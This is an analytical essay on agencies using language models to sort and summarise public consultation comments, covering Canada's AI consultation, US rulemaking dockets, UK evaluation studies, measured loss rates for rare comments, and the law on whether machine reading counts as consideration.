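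Scassa, a law professor, made a similar point about regulation in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. Scassa found calls throughout the summary for meaningful regulation and penalties for companies that break the rules, but its conclusion emphasises regulatory clarity, certification, audits and AI literacy. Scassa thought this a "rather convenient consensus" around the direction the government was already likely to take. The criticism is slightly too strong, because the conclusion does list strict liability laws among its security measures. Still, the demand for regulation is much weaker in the conclusion than in the middle of the summary. Since ISED does not say which passages the models wrote, outsiders cannot tell whether a model or an official weakened it.

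Other objections concern people who did not respond. The consultation lasted 30 days, and Scassa argues that short deadlines favour those with time and resources over small businesses, civil society groups and busy individuals. More than 150 people and organisations signed an open letter asking for more time, a more representative task force and better questions. Some critics boycotted the consultation and set up a rival, the People's Consultation on AI, which accepted submissions until 15 March 2026. A better pipeline could not have captured their views, because they chose not to submit them.

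The government's main defence is speed. ISED says the pipeline allowed "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time", months faster than traditional methods. Some saving is plausible, but a rough calculation suggests it may be smaller than that. Ten people could have read and labelled all 64,600 answers in about six weeks at two minutes per answer, or about 14 weeks at five minutes. ISED published its summary about three months after the consultation closed, so a moderately sized team might have read everything in roughly the same time if most answers were short.

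ISED's stronger defence is that it named the models, admitted that some of the text came from them, and released the public's answers and the task force reports as open data. Critics could therefore test the results as well as complain about the method. ISED also says that it consulted outside experts and followed federal guidance on responsible AI use. Scassa suspects that other government bodies have used generative AI on consultations without saying so, and argues that prompt publication of the underlying data should become standard practice.

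The law professor Michael Geist, as Scassa recounts, ran the task force reports through two language models, which he named, and got different results from ISED's. He argued that the government had not given the public the full picture and had softened the findings to suggest a consensus. The comparison shows that ISED's version was one of several possible readings, though not which one is right, since each AI summary depends on its instructions. Scassa warns that describing a technical process can make such a reading seem more objective than it is.

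Imbue's analysis of the AI accountability comments shows that fuller disclosure is practical. The company compared the model's answers with human ones and revised its unclear questions. For example, it first asked about loss of privacy and misuse of data together, and got more reliable answers when it asked only about loss of privacy. Imbue then published its code and explained its decisions so that readers could verify the results. ISED had a policy deadline and a larger set of answers, while Imbue was analysing a single docket for its own purposes. But publishing prompts, category definitions and the results of human checks would have taken ISED little extra time.

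### What BetaKit counted

BetaKit journalists tried to supply the missing numbers in *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*. They took four themes from ISED's summary, found common words with SketchEngine, a text-analysis tool, and used those words to build a list of keywords for each theme. They then ran a short program to count the entries that contained the keywords.

| Theme | Share of entries containing a keyword |
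|---|---|
| Economic growth | 35% |
| Ethical harms | 32% |
| Environmental harms | 27% |
| Productivity | 21% |

BetaKit's headline comparison was 35.6% for AI's economic benefits and 34.6% for its harms, from which BetaKit concluded that Canadians were as concerned about the harms as they were excited about the benefits. It does not explain how it got the 34.6% from the separate figures for ethical and environmental harms.

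Keyword counts measure what people wrote about, which may differ from what they believed. BetaKit counted "privacy" as a sign of concern about harm, so an entrepreneur who complained that privacy law was hurting start-ups would have counted as worried about AI. Someone who wrote that AI would never deliver economic growth could have counted as focused on its benefits. The result also depends on the word lists, since adding a few words to either could reverse a one-point gap.

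The results also depend on what counts as one entry. BetaKit found more than 89,000 mentions of economic growth in 35% of entries. That is about four mentions per matching entry if each entry was one answer, but more than 20 if each was one person's whole submission. An entry was therefore probably one answer, so someone who answered all 26 questions could have counted up to 26 times as much as someone who answered one.

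The questions may have skewed the results towards economic benefits. Ten of the 26 concerned adopting AI, commercialising it or scaling up companies, and only three came under safety and trust. People still raised harms almost as often, which suggests that concern about them was substantial and may have been stronger than the count implies. This finding also supports the complaint that ISED should have published numbers, because a minister who read only the summary would not have known how common these concerns were.

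When BetaKit asked how the government had weighted the responses, the minister's office pointed to the summary and the data file but did not answer. Researchers could use the data file to get a better estimate than either the pipeline or the keywords have provided. They could choose 400 respondents at random, read everything they wrote, and record whether each was mainly worried, mainly hopeful or both. This would estimate each share to within about five percentage points and take a few people at most a couple of weeks.

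## Whether a rare, valuable comment survives machine sorting

The dispute over Canada's summary was mostly about how many people held each view. But even in a perfect count, the only comment reporting an important fact would be one answer among 64,600. The night nurse's sentence about the locked patient record must get through every step of a pipeline before an official can act on it, and researchers have measured the losses at only some of those steps.

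### The odds for one comment

Suppose that step i of a pipeline keeps the nurse's point with probability r_i. If the losses at different steps are independent, the point survives all n steps with probability

P = r₁ × r₂ × ... × rₙ

One of these rates, the share of comments that can be processed into usable form, can be taken from real federal comments. *DOCKET* collected almost every available comment from 44 agencies but could process only about 71% of them, because some government records were unreachable and the software could not parse some PDFs. The share was 43% at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a main US body for AI standards, and above 95% at nine agencies, including the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which ran the US consultation on open AI models described earlier.

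The table starts from the measured rates and adds three guesses for the later steps.

| Step | Chance of keeping the point | Still there, all agencies | Still there, NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the file into usable text | 0.71 (NIST 0.43), measured | 71% | 43% |
| Extracting the point | 0.95, illustrative | 67% | 41% |
| Filing it under a theme where staff would look | 0.90, illustrative | 61% | 37% |
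| Mentioning it in the summary | 0.80, illustrative | 49% | 29% |

Although no single step looks disastrous, the nurse's point reaches the summary about half the time. An agency should do better than 71% at the first step, because it holds its own files and does not have to fetch them from a website. The loss probably falls on attachments, since a comment typed into the web form needs no conversion, while an engineer's scanned test report might fail to convert. If every file converted perfectly, the point would reach the summary 68% of the time.

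The estimate also depends on the assumption that the steps lose comments independently. If each step lost different comments, the same four rates would leave as few as 36% of them. If the steps all failed on the same difficult comments, 71% would survive. A larger worry is that the rates are averages over all comments, and a rare point may do worse than average at every step.

There is some direct evidence that errors compound. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) cites a test by Francis and colleagues in which language models listed themes and then sorted responses into them. The best model scored only 0.45 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of the model's labels that were right. If a model left a theme off its list, it could not assign any responses to that theme later.

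The nurse's sentence is far less likely to survive sorting if she adds it to her association's form letter. Adding a 20-word sentence to the end of a 200-word letter gives the two versions a Jaccard similarity of 0.91, so software with a threshold of 0.9 would treat hers as a copy. If the pipeline then read only one letter from each group, as *DOCKET*'s does, and chose it at random from 4,000, hers would have a 1 in 4,000 chance of being read.

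Staff without software may do no better. If they can read only 1,000 of 100,000 comments, chosen at random, they have a 1% chance of finding the nurse's comment. Reviewers at the Department for Transport reported taking 160 minutes on average to review 100 consultation answers, or 1.6 minutes each. At that speed, reading 1,000 comments takes about 27 hours, and reading 100,000 takes a year and a half of one person's time. Federal comments with long attachments would take longer.

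Most dockets are far smaller. An average one, with about 317 comments, would take little more than a day at the same speed. If staff read a random share of a docket, their chance of finding the comment equals that share, so an agency able to read more than half of a docket would do better to read it than to rely on this pipeline's summary.

A point is much more likely to reach staff if several people make it. If ten nurses independently reported the locked record, the pipeline would almost certainly include at least one of their comments in the summary, and staff who read a random 1% of all comments would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one.

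### Four models, four sets of themes

The illustrative figure of 0.90 for filing a comment under a useful theme may be too high. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium) on 1,260 comments about a US Department of Agriculture rule on the foods that shops must stock to accept food stamps. Each model first labelled the comments in its own words, then chose from 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up for an earlier study of the same docket. The researchers labelled 150 comments by hand to check the results.

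| Result | Models' own labels | Expert categories |
|---|---|---|
| Stance matched the human label | 93–96% | 91–93% |
| Theme matched the human label | Not scored | 41–70% |
| All four models agreed on the theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Models split between two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Models chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Models disagreed on stance | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The choice of model affected the themes an official would see more than rewording the instructions did. Gemini and GPT-5.4 each produced over 230 themes on average, while Mistral produced 137. An agency that checked only stance would miss this difference and conclude that the four models were interchangeable.

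The 1.4% figure somewhat overstates the disagreement. Models that write their own labels naturally use different words, and although the researchers combined labels with similar meanings, they had no principled way to decide how similar two labels had to be to be merged. The expert categories avoid this problem because every model chose from the same list, but the models still failed to agree fully on about 70% of comments.

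Mistral's theme accuracy of 41% measures agreement with one human reading, so the model was not necessarily wrong about the other 59%. Najera and colleagues argue that many comments support several reasonable readings. In one of their examples, a convenience store worker objected to keeping a fixed number of units of each product on display because perishable food would spoil. Gemini labelled this "Inventory waste", GPT-5.4 chose "small store burden", and Llama and Mistral chose "small business impact". All of these labels are defensible, but an official who sees only a count for "small business impact" would not learn that the worker was concerned about food spoiling.

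If the lowest and highest theme scores replaced 0.90 in the calculation above, the nurse's point would survive between 22% and 38% of the time. That is too pessimistic as a forecast, because staff could still find a misfiled comment if they read the comments it was grouped with and not just a summary of them.

Several models together also missed some possible readings. In a smaller study of 40 comments, a person labelled each comment, looked at all the models' labels, and then revised 21 of their own. Nine of the revisions introduced a framing that neither the person nor any model had used in the first round. This is thin evidence about AI policy because the study had one annotator and used one docket on food policy. Comments on AI policy may be less repetitive, and the models' themes could diverge even more.

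### Unusual opinions in summaries

Summaries lose more than labels do because they have limited space. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarised opinions from the American public. For one part of the study, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from most people's. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

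Across all the models, summaries represented self-described minority opinions less well than others. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, and found average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When they chose opinions at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

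The 0.08 gap is slightly larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models, which was about 0.07. The measurement is rough, since the scoring model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's. It also concerns groups of unusual opinions, about a tenth of the total in the software's case, and nobody in the study checked whether a point made by exactly one person appeared in the summary.

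The people who felt they were in a minority and the people who said something unusual overlapped by less than 10%. One participant described using AI to ferment kombucha, which hardly anyone else would mention, but did not see this as a minority view. An agency therefore could not find rare comments by asking people to tick a box if theirs was unusual. The nurse, for example, may assume that every hospital has told the agency about the locked record.

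The summaries improved as the models received more opinions, but only up to about 100. A model that receives thousands of comments at once may use most of them only as further support for what it has already found.

A comment's position in a long file can also matter. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared its version with the original speech. The reconstructions tended to be least accurate for speakers in the middle of a debate. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left out many of these speakers entirely, while GPT-5 showed the least bias.

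Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this bias. The bias shrank in all five models when they summarised each speech separately, then combined the results by issue, position, argument and proposal. Summaries were still less faithful for speakers of languages other than English and better for left-of-centre parties. The study of American opinions found no meaningful effect of order, probably because its texts were much shorter. A docket of long letters is more like the parliamentary debates.

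*Gavel* (2026), a test of summaries of long court cases, supports the same conclusion. The five best models did worst on rare items such as settlement terms, which appeared in only 8 of 100 cases. Software that went through the documents piece by piece found 28.2 percentage points more of the required information than those models' summaries contained, a relative gain of 60%, which implies a rise from about 47% to 75%. An agency that wants to keep the nurse's point should therefore have the software process her letter on its own before it writes about the docket as a whole, though the piece-by-piece method in *Gavel* still missed about a quarter of the information.

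The night nurse's difficulty with formal English could also put her at a disadvantage. The Department for Transport found no significant loss of accuracy for people whose main language was not English, but it had recruited them through a website for paid research, where good written English is probably common. The finding may therefore not apply to her.

The most encouraging evidence is a Google DeepMind experiment with 5,734 UK residents, described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026). A language model wrote statements meant to capture a group's common ground. Participants preferred them to statements by human mediators, and the model's revised versions included objections from people in the minority. Participants' views still tended to move towards the majority's. The experiment was built around criticism and revision, whereas people who comment on a federal rule ordinarily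 see the agency's account of their comments only when the rule is final.

### What a flood of generated comments does

A campaign can make a rare point harder to find by adding other comments to the docket. Suppose a docket holds 10,000 comments and staff read 1,000 at random, so they have a 10% chance of reading a particular nurse's comment. If software vendors then add 90,000 generated letters and staff still read 1,000, the chance falls to 1%.

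Software that processes every comment avoids that loss, but the flood still affects its themes and summaries. If 600 of the original 10,000 comments (6%) came from hospital staff who mentioned locked records, the same 600 would make up 0.6% after the flood. Methods for analysing consultations often treat themes below 5% as unimportant. The Department for Transport's calculator for deciding how many answers staff should review assumes that a main theme appears in at least 5% of them. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which tested the UK government's Consult software on a consultation about disability benefits, excluded themes below 5% when checking whether the software ranked themes correctly.

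Removing duplicates would bring the hospital staff's share back to about 6% if the 90,000 letters were copies of one text. If a language model had worded each letter differently, officials would have to weigh each group of arguments without being misled by its size. The added letters would probably add most to themes such as unclear requirements and requests for changes, because those dominated the generated claims in the benchmark built on *DOCKET*.

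If only 1% of the vendors' 90,000 letters described a made-up incident at a named hospital, staff looking for unusual comments would have to check 900 false reports alongside the nurse's. Text aimed at the model that summarizes the comments can also skew the summary. Gudiño-Rosero's *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studied this risk in AI-assisted deliberation.

### The case for machine reading

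These losses have to be weighed against what overworked staff miss. Before ChatGPT, Livermore, Eidelman and Grom (2018) argued in *Computationally Assisted Regulatory Participation* that language software could help agencies handle large volumes of comments and learn more from them. Corcoran (2023) warned that agencies may lack the resources to consider and answer millions of comments.

The main advantage of machine sorting is that it processes every comment. The Department for Transport acknowledges that for larger consultations, staff sometimes analyse only a sample. Even when they read every answer, they usually draw up their list of themes from a subset, and the department's guidance recommends using 100 to 200 answers. If 5,000 people respond and staff draw up the list from 150 answers, a point that only one person made has a 3% chance of appearing in them. Staff who come across the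 point later may add a new theme, or may put it under an existing one to save time.

People also tire. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) compared an AI tool's labels with human ones and found that mismatches rose modestly over the last 20% of documents. The researchers suggest that the human coders grew tired or gradually changed how they applied the labels, but they could not confirm this, and the later documents may have been harder to label.

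Several evaluations report that software agrees with people at least as well as people agree with each other. According to Think Digital Partners (2025), Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240. It agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other 55% of the time. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the output, which is less than two seconds per response, so they cannot have read most of the responses.

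The disability benefits evaluation is more detailed. It drew on 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses:

| Comparison | Identical labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers | 65% | 0.710 |

These figures favor Consult because reviewers corrected labels it had already assigned instead of labeling responses from scratch. Two people who edit the same draft separately will often end up further from each other than either is from the draft, because each makes changes the other does not. Consult's lead over the human baseline could therefore come partly from the design of the test.

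The Department for Transport ran a fairer comparison, in which people labelled most of the responses without seeing the software's answers. It measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two labellers agree perfectly. Across ten questions, the software agreed with people at 0.56, and people agreed with each other at 0.52. Paid online workers had labelled eight of those questions. Two of the department's researchers independently labelled a ninth, and they agreed with each other at 0.77, while the software reached only 0.60. That comparison covered just 50 responses, but it suggests software can match hurried labellers more easily than careful ones.

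Consult's mistakes were also mostly omissions, which would hurt the nurse. Reviewers added 19,047 theme labels that it had left out and removed 6,498 that it should not have applied. They marked 4.5% of responses "None of the above", meaning that the person had made a real point that no listed theme covered. That is about 3,200 of that phase's 70,738 responses, and an official looking for unexpected problems should start with them, although the evaluators took the figure as reassurance that they had missed no common theme. Consult could not have set these responses aside by itself, because only the reviewers could choose "None of the above".

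### A tool built to find rare points

The Department for Transport's own tool extracts main themes and also "golden insights", which few people may have mentioned but which matter to the policy. The department, which runs about 55 consultations a year, developed the tool with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Staff review the extracted list alongside a random sample of responses, and can add, reword or drop entries.

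In live use, the tool found 90% of the 749 golden insights on the final lists. This is the most relevant published figure on whether a rare, valuable comment survives sorting, but it is probably too high, because reviewers started from the tool's own list and could add a missing insight only if they came across it.

How much that matters depends on how many answers the reviewers read. In a consultation on booking driving tests, which drew about 25,600 answers per question, the tool scored 100% on golden insights. If reviewers had read 200 of those answers, they would have had a 0.8% chance of seeing any particular one, so the tool could have missed dozens of points made by only one person and still scored 100%. It also scored 100% in a consultation on cutting emissions from ports, which had about 34 answers per question. The team read every answer there, so that result is much better evidence,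 although a rare point is easier to find among 34 answers than in a large docket. On a broader call for ideas about transport, with about 2,300 answers per question, the tool scored 84%.

In a blind test, researchers drew up their own themes without seeing the tool's, and the tool found 124 of their 165 themes (75%). That share ranged from 57% to 85% across questions. The researchers' lists mixed rare and common themes, and the department did not report results for the rare ones separately. Half of the tool's themes matched nothing on those lists. Some may have been real points that the researchers overlooked and others may have been inventions, but the automated comparison did not show which were which.

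The department's advice on how many answers to review shows why ordinary checks miss rare points. For a consultation with 5,000 answers and 15 main themes, its calculator recommends reading 120. A theme that appears in 5% of answers would be missing from about 0.2% of such samples, while a point made in only one answer would be missing from 97.6%. The check works well for its stated purpose of making sure staff miss no main theme.

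### Designing a pipeline that keeps rare comments

The first thing to fix is file conversion. In the earlier calculation, raising its success rate from 0.71 to 0.95 would increase the chance that the nurse's comment reaches the summary from 49% to 65%. Raising the summary's rate to 0.95 would increase that chance only to 58%. Software can list every file it failed to read, and staff could open those themselves.

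Themes should also come partly from the comments. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) applied a pipeline to 4,322 submissions on the European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law. The pipeline attached a source quotation to each extraction. Besides the topics the researchers had defined in advance, it produced others that a fixed list would have missed, such as age verification, censorship by payment processors and ownership of digital goods.

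To find single facts, an agency can use an outlier queue, a list of the most unusual comments for staff to read in full. The study of American opinions turned each opinion into an embedding and scored it with a standard method called the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the space is around an opinion and around its nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means that the two are about equally crowded, so the opinion is not an outlier. A score of 3 means that the space around its neighbours is, on average, three times as dense as the space around it. The researchers scored opinions within each stance or topic, so that someone who supported a policy for an odd reason would stand out from other supporters, and selected the 10% with the highest scores.

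Ten percent of a 100,000-comment docket is 10,000 comments, which would take one person about seven weeks to read at 1.6 minutes each. Many would be unusual but not useful, like the kombucha answer. Staff could shorten the queue by searching for particular kinds of comment. The Department for Transport's tool can optionally flag personal experience, concrete proposals or technical expertise. A flag for first-hand experience of hospital software would be better for finding the nurse's comment than a flag for strangeness. The software should also score each point separately, so that a new fact inside a form letter can still stand out.

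Reading the smallest groups first follows the same logic. Once software has grouped the comments by meaning, staff usually start with the biggest groups, which contain the arguments they are most likely to know already. If they instead read every comment that was in a group of five or fewer or fitted no group, the nurse's point would no longer depend on a summary. In the earlier calculation, that raises its chance of reaching a person from 49% to 61%, or to 81% if the software could also convert 95% of files. Campaign letters would mostly stay in the large groups, unless they contained invented details. Some grouping software makes this harder. One method that the Department for Transport tried set the minimum group size as a percentage of the dataset, so a lone comment could never form a group and staff would see it only if they read the ungrouped comments.

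Running several models helps only if the agency combines their answers correctly. Suppose three models each have a 40% chance of detecting the nurse's point, independently of one another. If the pipeline keeps whatever any model detects, the point survives 78% of the time. If it keeps only what at least two models detect, the point survives 35% of the time, which is worse than using one model. The Department for Transport's tool combines themes from several passes when it draws up its list, but uses a majority vote when it assigns themes to responses. Voting makes the counts more accurate by removing stray labels, but it is a poor way to find rare points. Real models also miss some of the same points, so adding more would help less than this example suggests.

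Najera and colleagues propose keeping every model's label and having staff read the comments on which the models disagree. In their food-stamp docket, using the expert categories, the models assigned three or more different themes to a comment or disagreed on its stance in 266 of 1,260 cases. Reading those comments would take about a fifth of the effort of reading them all. Adding the comments that split the models between two themes would raise that to 70%, which would save little effort. The method cannot catch a comment that all the models misread in the same way.

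Disagreement is still a better signal than a model's own confidence. The Department for Transport had hoped to use the probabilities its models assigned to their answers to warn staff about doubtful labels. But the models assigned a probability near 100% to every label tested, including ones that human reviewers thought were wrong.

### Planting comments to measure what gets lost

An agency could measure how often rare, valuable comments survive machine sorting by planting some in a copy of an old docket, which would keep the invented comments out of the public record. It would add perhaps 100 comments, each containing one new and checkable fact, and run the copy through its software. Staff who did not know what had been planted would write their usual brief from the output. The agency would then count how many of the facts reached the extracted points, the theme summaries and the brief.

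No one appears to have published such a test for public comments. The closest is in *DOCKET*, whose software found 88% of the comments that the FCC had cited by name. Those comments had already caught an official's attention, so the result is little help in judging whether the software would find ones that nobody noticed. People also checked a sample of labels from eleven steps of that pipeline and confirmed 95% of them, but this check didn't measure how many points the software had failed to extract. AI developers often test whether a model can retrieve a sentence hidden in a long document, but their question tells the model what to look for. An official reading comments would not know to look for a locked record until someone mentioned it.

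The planted comments would have to resemble real ones. In the test by Francis and colleagues that the Department for Transport cites, 20 models found between 46% and 80% of the themes that people had identified in human responses, and did much better on responses that a language model had written. An agency should therefore ask nurses, engineers and small businesses to write the planted comments. It should also vary the format, putting some facts in two-line web entries, some on page 40 of a PDF, some in scans, and some in sentences added to form letters. Comparing these groups would show which kinds of information are lost at each processing step.

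The same docket could then go through the pipeline again with 90,000 generated letters added, to measure the effect of a flood. Staff working without the software, in the time they would normally have, would provide a human baseline for rare points, which existing evaluations lack.

A test with 100 planted comments would give a usable estimate. If 49 of the facts reached the brief, the true rate would probably lie between 39% and 59%. If 95 did, it would probably lie between 89% and 98%, and the agency would have much better grounds for relying on the software than a 93% score on stance provides.

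## What the law requires and which safeguards are proposed

No court appears to have decided whether an agency has considered a comment that only a language model read. Section 553 requires agencies to consider comments but does not specify who must do it. Suppose the health agency in the night nurse's example runs 50,000 comments through a model, staff read only the summary, and the summary omits the locked record. Under settled doctrine, a hospital that sued over the final rule could argue that the agency had failed to answer a significant comment, and the agency could not defend itself by blaming the software. The argument that the agency broke the law by leaving the reading to a model, even if its published responses happen to cover the nurse's point, is untested.

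### Why machine reading might count

The officials who sign federal rules rarely read whole dockets. Staff and contractors have long read for them, and on one view, using a model extends this practice. The IBM Center for The Business of Government, which is backed by a company that sells AI, argues that AI can help agencies address every substantive comment. It cites a 2020 rulemaking on environmental reviews that drew over 1.1 million comments. At the 1.6 minutes per answer that British reviewers needed, one person working full time would take about 16 years to read them all, though grouping duplicates would shorten this.

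Courts also concentrate on what an agency publishes. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, argue that if a rule's stated reasoning is adequate, a judge is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI unless something outside the rule suggests that it relied on AI too much. Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, which summarises their argument, adds that judges may not look further because they usually decide from the record the agency compiled and presume that officials did their work properly.

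The same essay reports a warning from the legal scholar Adam Crews that judges in the 1960s and 1970s were willing to add procedures to the APA, but today's judges prefer to look for a basis in the statute. A lawsuit asking them to create a rule about AI could lead them to cut back the older protections instead.

### Why it might not count

The best precedent for the opposite view concerns human summaries. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, has written that an official who depends on "severely skewed staff summaries" may fail to give comments the consideration that the law requires. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis of Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, argue that an agency could break this rule by having a model analyse and answer comments and approving the result without independent human review. They acknowledge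 that the limits of the rule are far from clear. "Severely skewed" is also a demanding standard. A summary that gives the main arguments fairly might pass even if it drops the one sentence, from a nurse, that the agency most needed.

Some official plans would come close to automatic approval. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up to cut spending and regulation, proposed 12 minutes of human review for an AI-generated proposal to repeal a rule. It allowed 0.01 seconds of review per comment, or about 17 minutes for 100,000 comments. EPA, by contrast, has said that its staff will supervise the software throughout. Ascher and Lewis accept that this kind of human involvement would change their analysis, but leave open how much would be enough.

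Their other argument comes from cases about mathematical models. When an agency bases a rule on such a model, courts expect it to explain the model's assumptions and defend them if someone objects. By analogy, an agency that sorts comments with a language model should explain why it chose that model, what instructions it gave and how it checked the results. The analogy is imperfect, because a pollution model supplies evidence for a rule while sorting software only directs staff to evidence. It is stronger when staff read only the software's output.

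Lee reported in August 2026 that former federal officials had warned that courts might overturn actions associated with AI. The article also quotes Hans van Oostrom of the University of Florida, who finds AI difficult to reconcile with reasoned decision-making because people generally cannot tell how current systems reach their conclusions. This problem is more serious when a model chooses a policy than when it sorts comment letters. Staff can check a model's labels against the letters, as they can a contractor's, without knowing how either reached them. An agency that had measured its software's errors would have a good answer to van Oostrom's concern.

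Other scholars object even to accurate machine reading. Aida argues in *Ticking the Boxes* that Congress wrote section 553 with human readers in mind and that agencies could use AI to complete its steps while engaging only superficially with the comments. Corcoran distinguishes four purposes of notice and comment: accuracy, accountability to courts, democratic legitimacy and "the right to be taken seriously". Software might improve accuracy by finding more of the relevant comments and still leave a commenter with no human reader. That is a loss for the commenter, but a court would find it hard to measure, so a plaintiff would do better to show that the software missed something.

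The practical obstacle is proving what happened to a comment. Nachmany, in *Artificial Intelligence, Modernizing Regulatory Review, and the Duty to Respond*, warns that some uses of AI in the comment process could frustrate judicial review. If an agency keeps no record of its prompts, labels and rankings, a judge can see that the final rule doesn't mention locked records but not whether an official rejected the point or a model left it out. The hospital could still win because the agency didn't answer the point, but it would have much more trouble proving that nobody had read the nurse's letter.

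### What a ruling on humanities grants adds

The closest court ruling concerns the humanities grants that DOGE staff screened with ChatGPT for links to diversity programmes. The National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, in April 2025. In May 2026 a federal judge in New York held in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them (McMahon, 2026).

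The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", according to SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*. By the same reasoning, an agency would be responsible if its software dropped a comment. A 1981 appeals court opinion on computer modelling similarly placed responsibility for a policy decision "with the agency rather than the computer".

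The ruling is weak authority on the rest of the question. It binds no other court. Its three grounds did not include the plaintiffs' claim that the agency acted arbitrarily by cancelling grants without considering each one, which is the claim closest to a dispute over comments. The plaintiffs also had emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony showing how staff used ChatGPT, while someone who challenges a rule usually has only the record the agency compiled.

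### Requests for information

The duties in section 553, including the duty to consider comments, do not apply to a request for information (RFI). Officials could have had a model read all 10,068 published responses to the AI Action Plan RFI, looked at one page of output and written the plan without breaking that law.

The First Amendment still applies to an agency that runs an RFI. If officials told a model to discard every response that criticised AI companies, commenters could cite the humanities ruling to argue viewpoint discrimination. The case would be hard to win, because the Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the Constitution gives people no right to make officials listen, and because a person whose response goes unread has not lost a grant. In practice, respondents have to rely on whatever the agency promises. The safeguards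 in law and guidance described below mostly don't cover them either.

### Three American texts

In June 2021, ACUS adopted a non-binding, 17-paragraph recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. In November 2024, two months before the administration changed, then-OIRA head Revesz described what the White House was doing about the same three kinds of comment.

The third text is a bill, H.R. 9643, sponsored by Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana, which was before a House committee in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would amend the E-Government Act of 2002, the law behind online dockets. Apart from a committee's new name and a few small corrections, its text is the same as that of H.R. 7528, the House Oversight Committee's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024), which James Comer of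 Kentucky put forward in a revised version in March 2024. The earlier bill did not become law. The new one does not reflect what campaigns and agencies have done with language models since.

| Subject | ACUS, 2021 | OIRA, 2024 | H.R. 9643 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass comments | Agencies may post one example, or only the text that differs | Tools for grouping copies | Agencies must label them where practicable, and may post one copy with a count |
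| Checking for a human sender | Agencies should consider a CAPTCHA | CAPTCHA in use, more checks planned | Agencies must check as far as possible |
| Generated comments | Flag them where feasible | No specific rule | Each agency must adopt a policy |
| False names | Let people have the comment anonymised or removed | Informal working group of agency staff | Nothing |
| Agencies disclosing their own AI | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
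| Force | Advice | Description of current work | Binding if enacted |

H.R. 9643 defines a comment as a submission under section 553(c), which excludes responses to requests for information (RFIs). Much federal consultation on AI policy would therefore fall outside the definition.

The bill's deadlines are also in an awkward order, because agencies would have one year to adopt policies on generated comments, while GAO would have two years to report on how to identify them. The White House budget office would issue guidance within 240 days, but the topics the bill lists for that guidance are mass comments and human senders, not AI-written text.

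ACUS has begun a broader project on how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including their use of contractors and AI. It asked for public comments on 26 October 2026 in Federal Register document 2026-21742. The Yale Journal on Regulation reported that consultants would be paid at most $25,000 in total and would present their work to the full membership in December 2027 or June 2028. Any recommendation is at least a year away, and the fee would not pay for much software testing.

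### Labelling and grouping mass comments

The bill would require agencies to label comments from mass campaigns in a form that people and software can read. If the letters are variations on a standard text, the agency could post one with the total number received. This would shorten dockets and stop readers from mistaking copies for separate arguments. Agencies would pay for the software, and ACUS wants GSA to provide a common tool.

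Under the bill, if the nurse adds her sentence to her association's letter, the agency could post another member's version and leave hers out of the public docket. The agency would still have the same duty to consider mass comments, but the hospital's lawyers, reporters and researchers could no longer find her sentence online. ACUS offered a better option, posting only the text that differs from the standard letter. It also wanted duplicate-finding software to have search functions like those in commercial legal databases, which pick out unique content.

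ACUS suggested that organisers send one submission with many signatures. Because GSA removed the Regulations.gov field for the number of people an attachment represents, the docket's automatic total would presumably count that submission once. Under the bill, the agency would work out how many people the submission represents and attach that number to the posted copy. This number would be harder to inflate than one the sender types in.

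In attached statements, three ACUS members disagreed about the value of mass comments. Richard Pierce blamed the whole problem on the public's mistaken belief that rulemaking is a vote, and he wanted ACUS to consider discouraging mass comment campaigns. Randolph May recalled that the volume of net neutrality comments often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system and made useful comments nearly impossible to find.

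Nina Mendelson replied that agencies also decide questions of value, on which ordinary people's views are relevant. Her best example is a Coast Guard plan for live-fire weapons practice on the Great Lakes. The Coast Guard considered the plan justified and low-risk, but abandoned it after public resistance that earlier consultation would have revealed. Mendelson thinks agencies should treat a large volume of comments as a reason to investigate and give it at least a brief answer. They could do this and still group the letters, provided that staff read what individuals added.

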